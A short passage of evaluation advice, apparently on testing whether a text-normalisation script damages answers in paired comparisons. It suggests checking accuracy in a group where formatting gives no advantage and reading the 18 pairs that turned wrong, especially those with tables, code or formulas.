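The middle group is the best place to check whether normalisation is damaging the answers, because formatting gives neither answer much advantage there. If accuracy in that group fell from 80 to 70, the normalisation would probably be destroying content. The developer should also read the 18 pairs that became wrong, starting with those that contain tables, code or formulas. Some of them will have been right before only because of formatting, but a damaged formula like the one in the retry example is caused by a fault in the script and is easy to fix.
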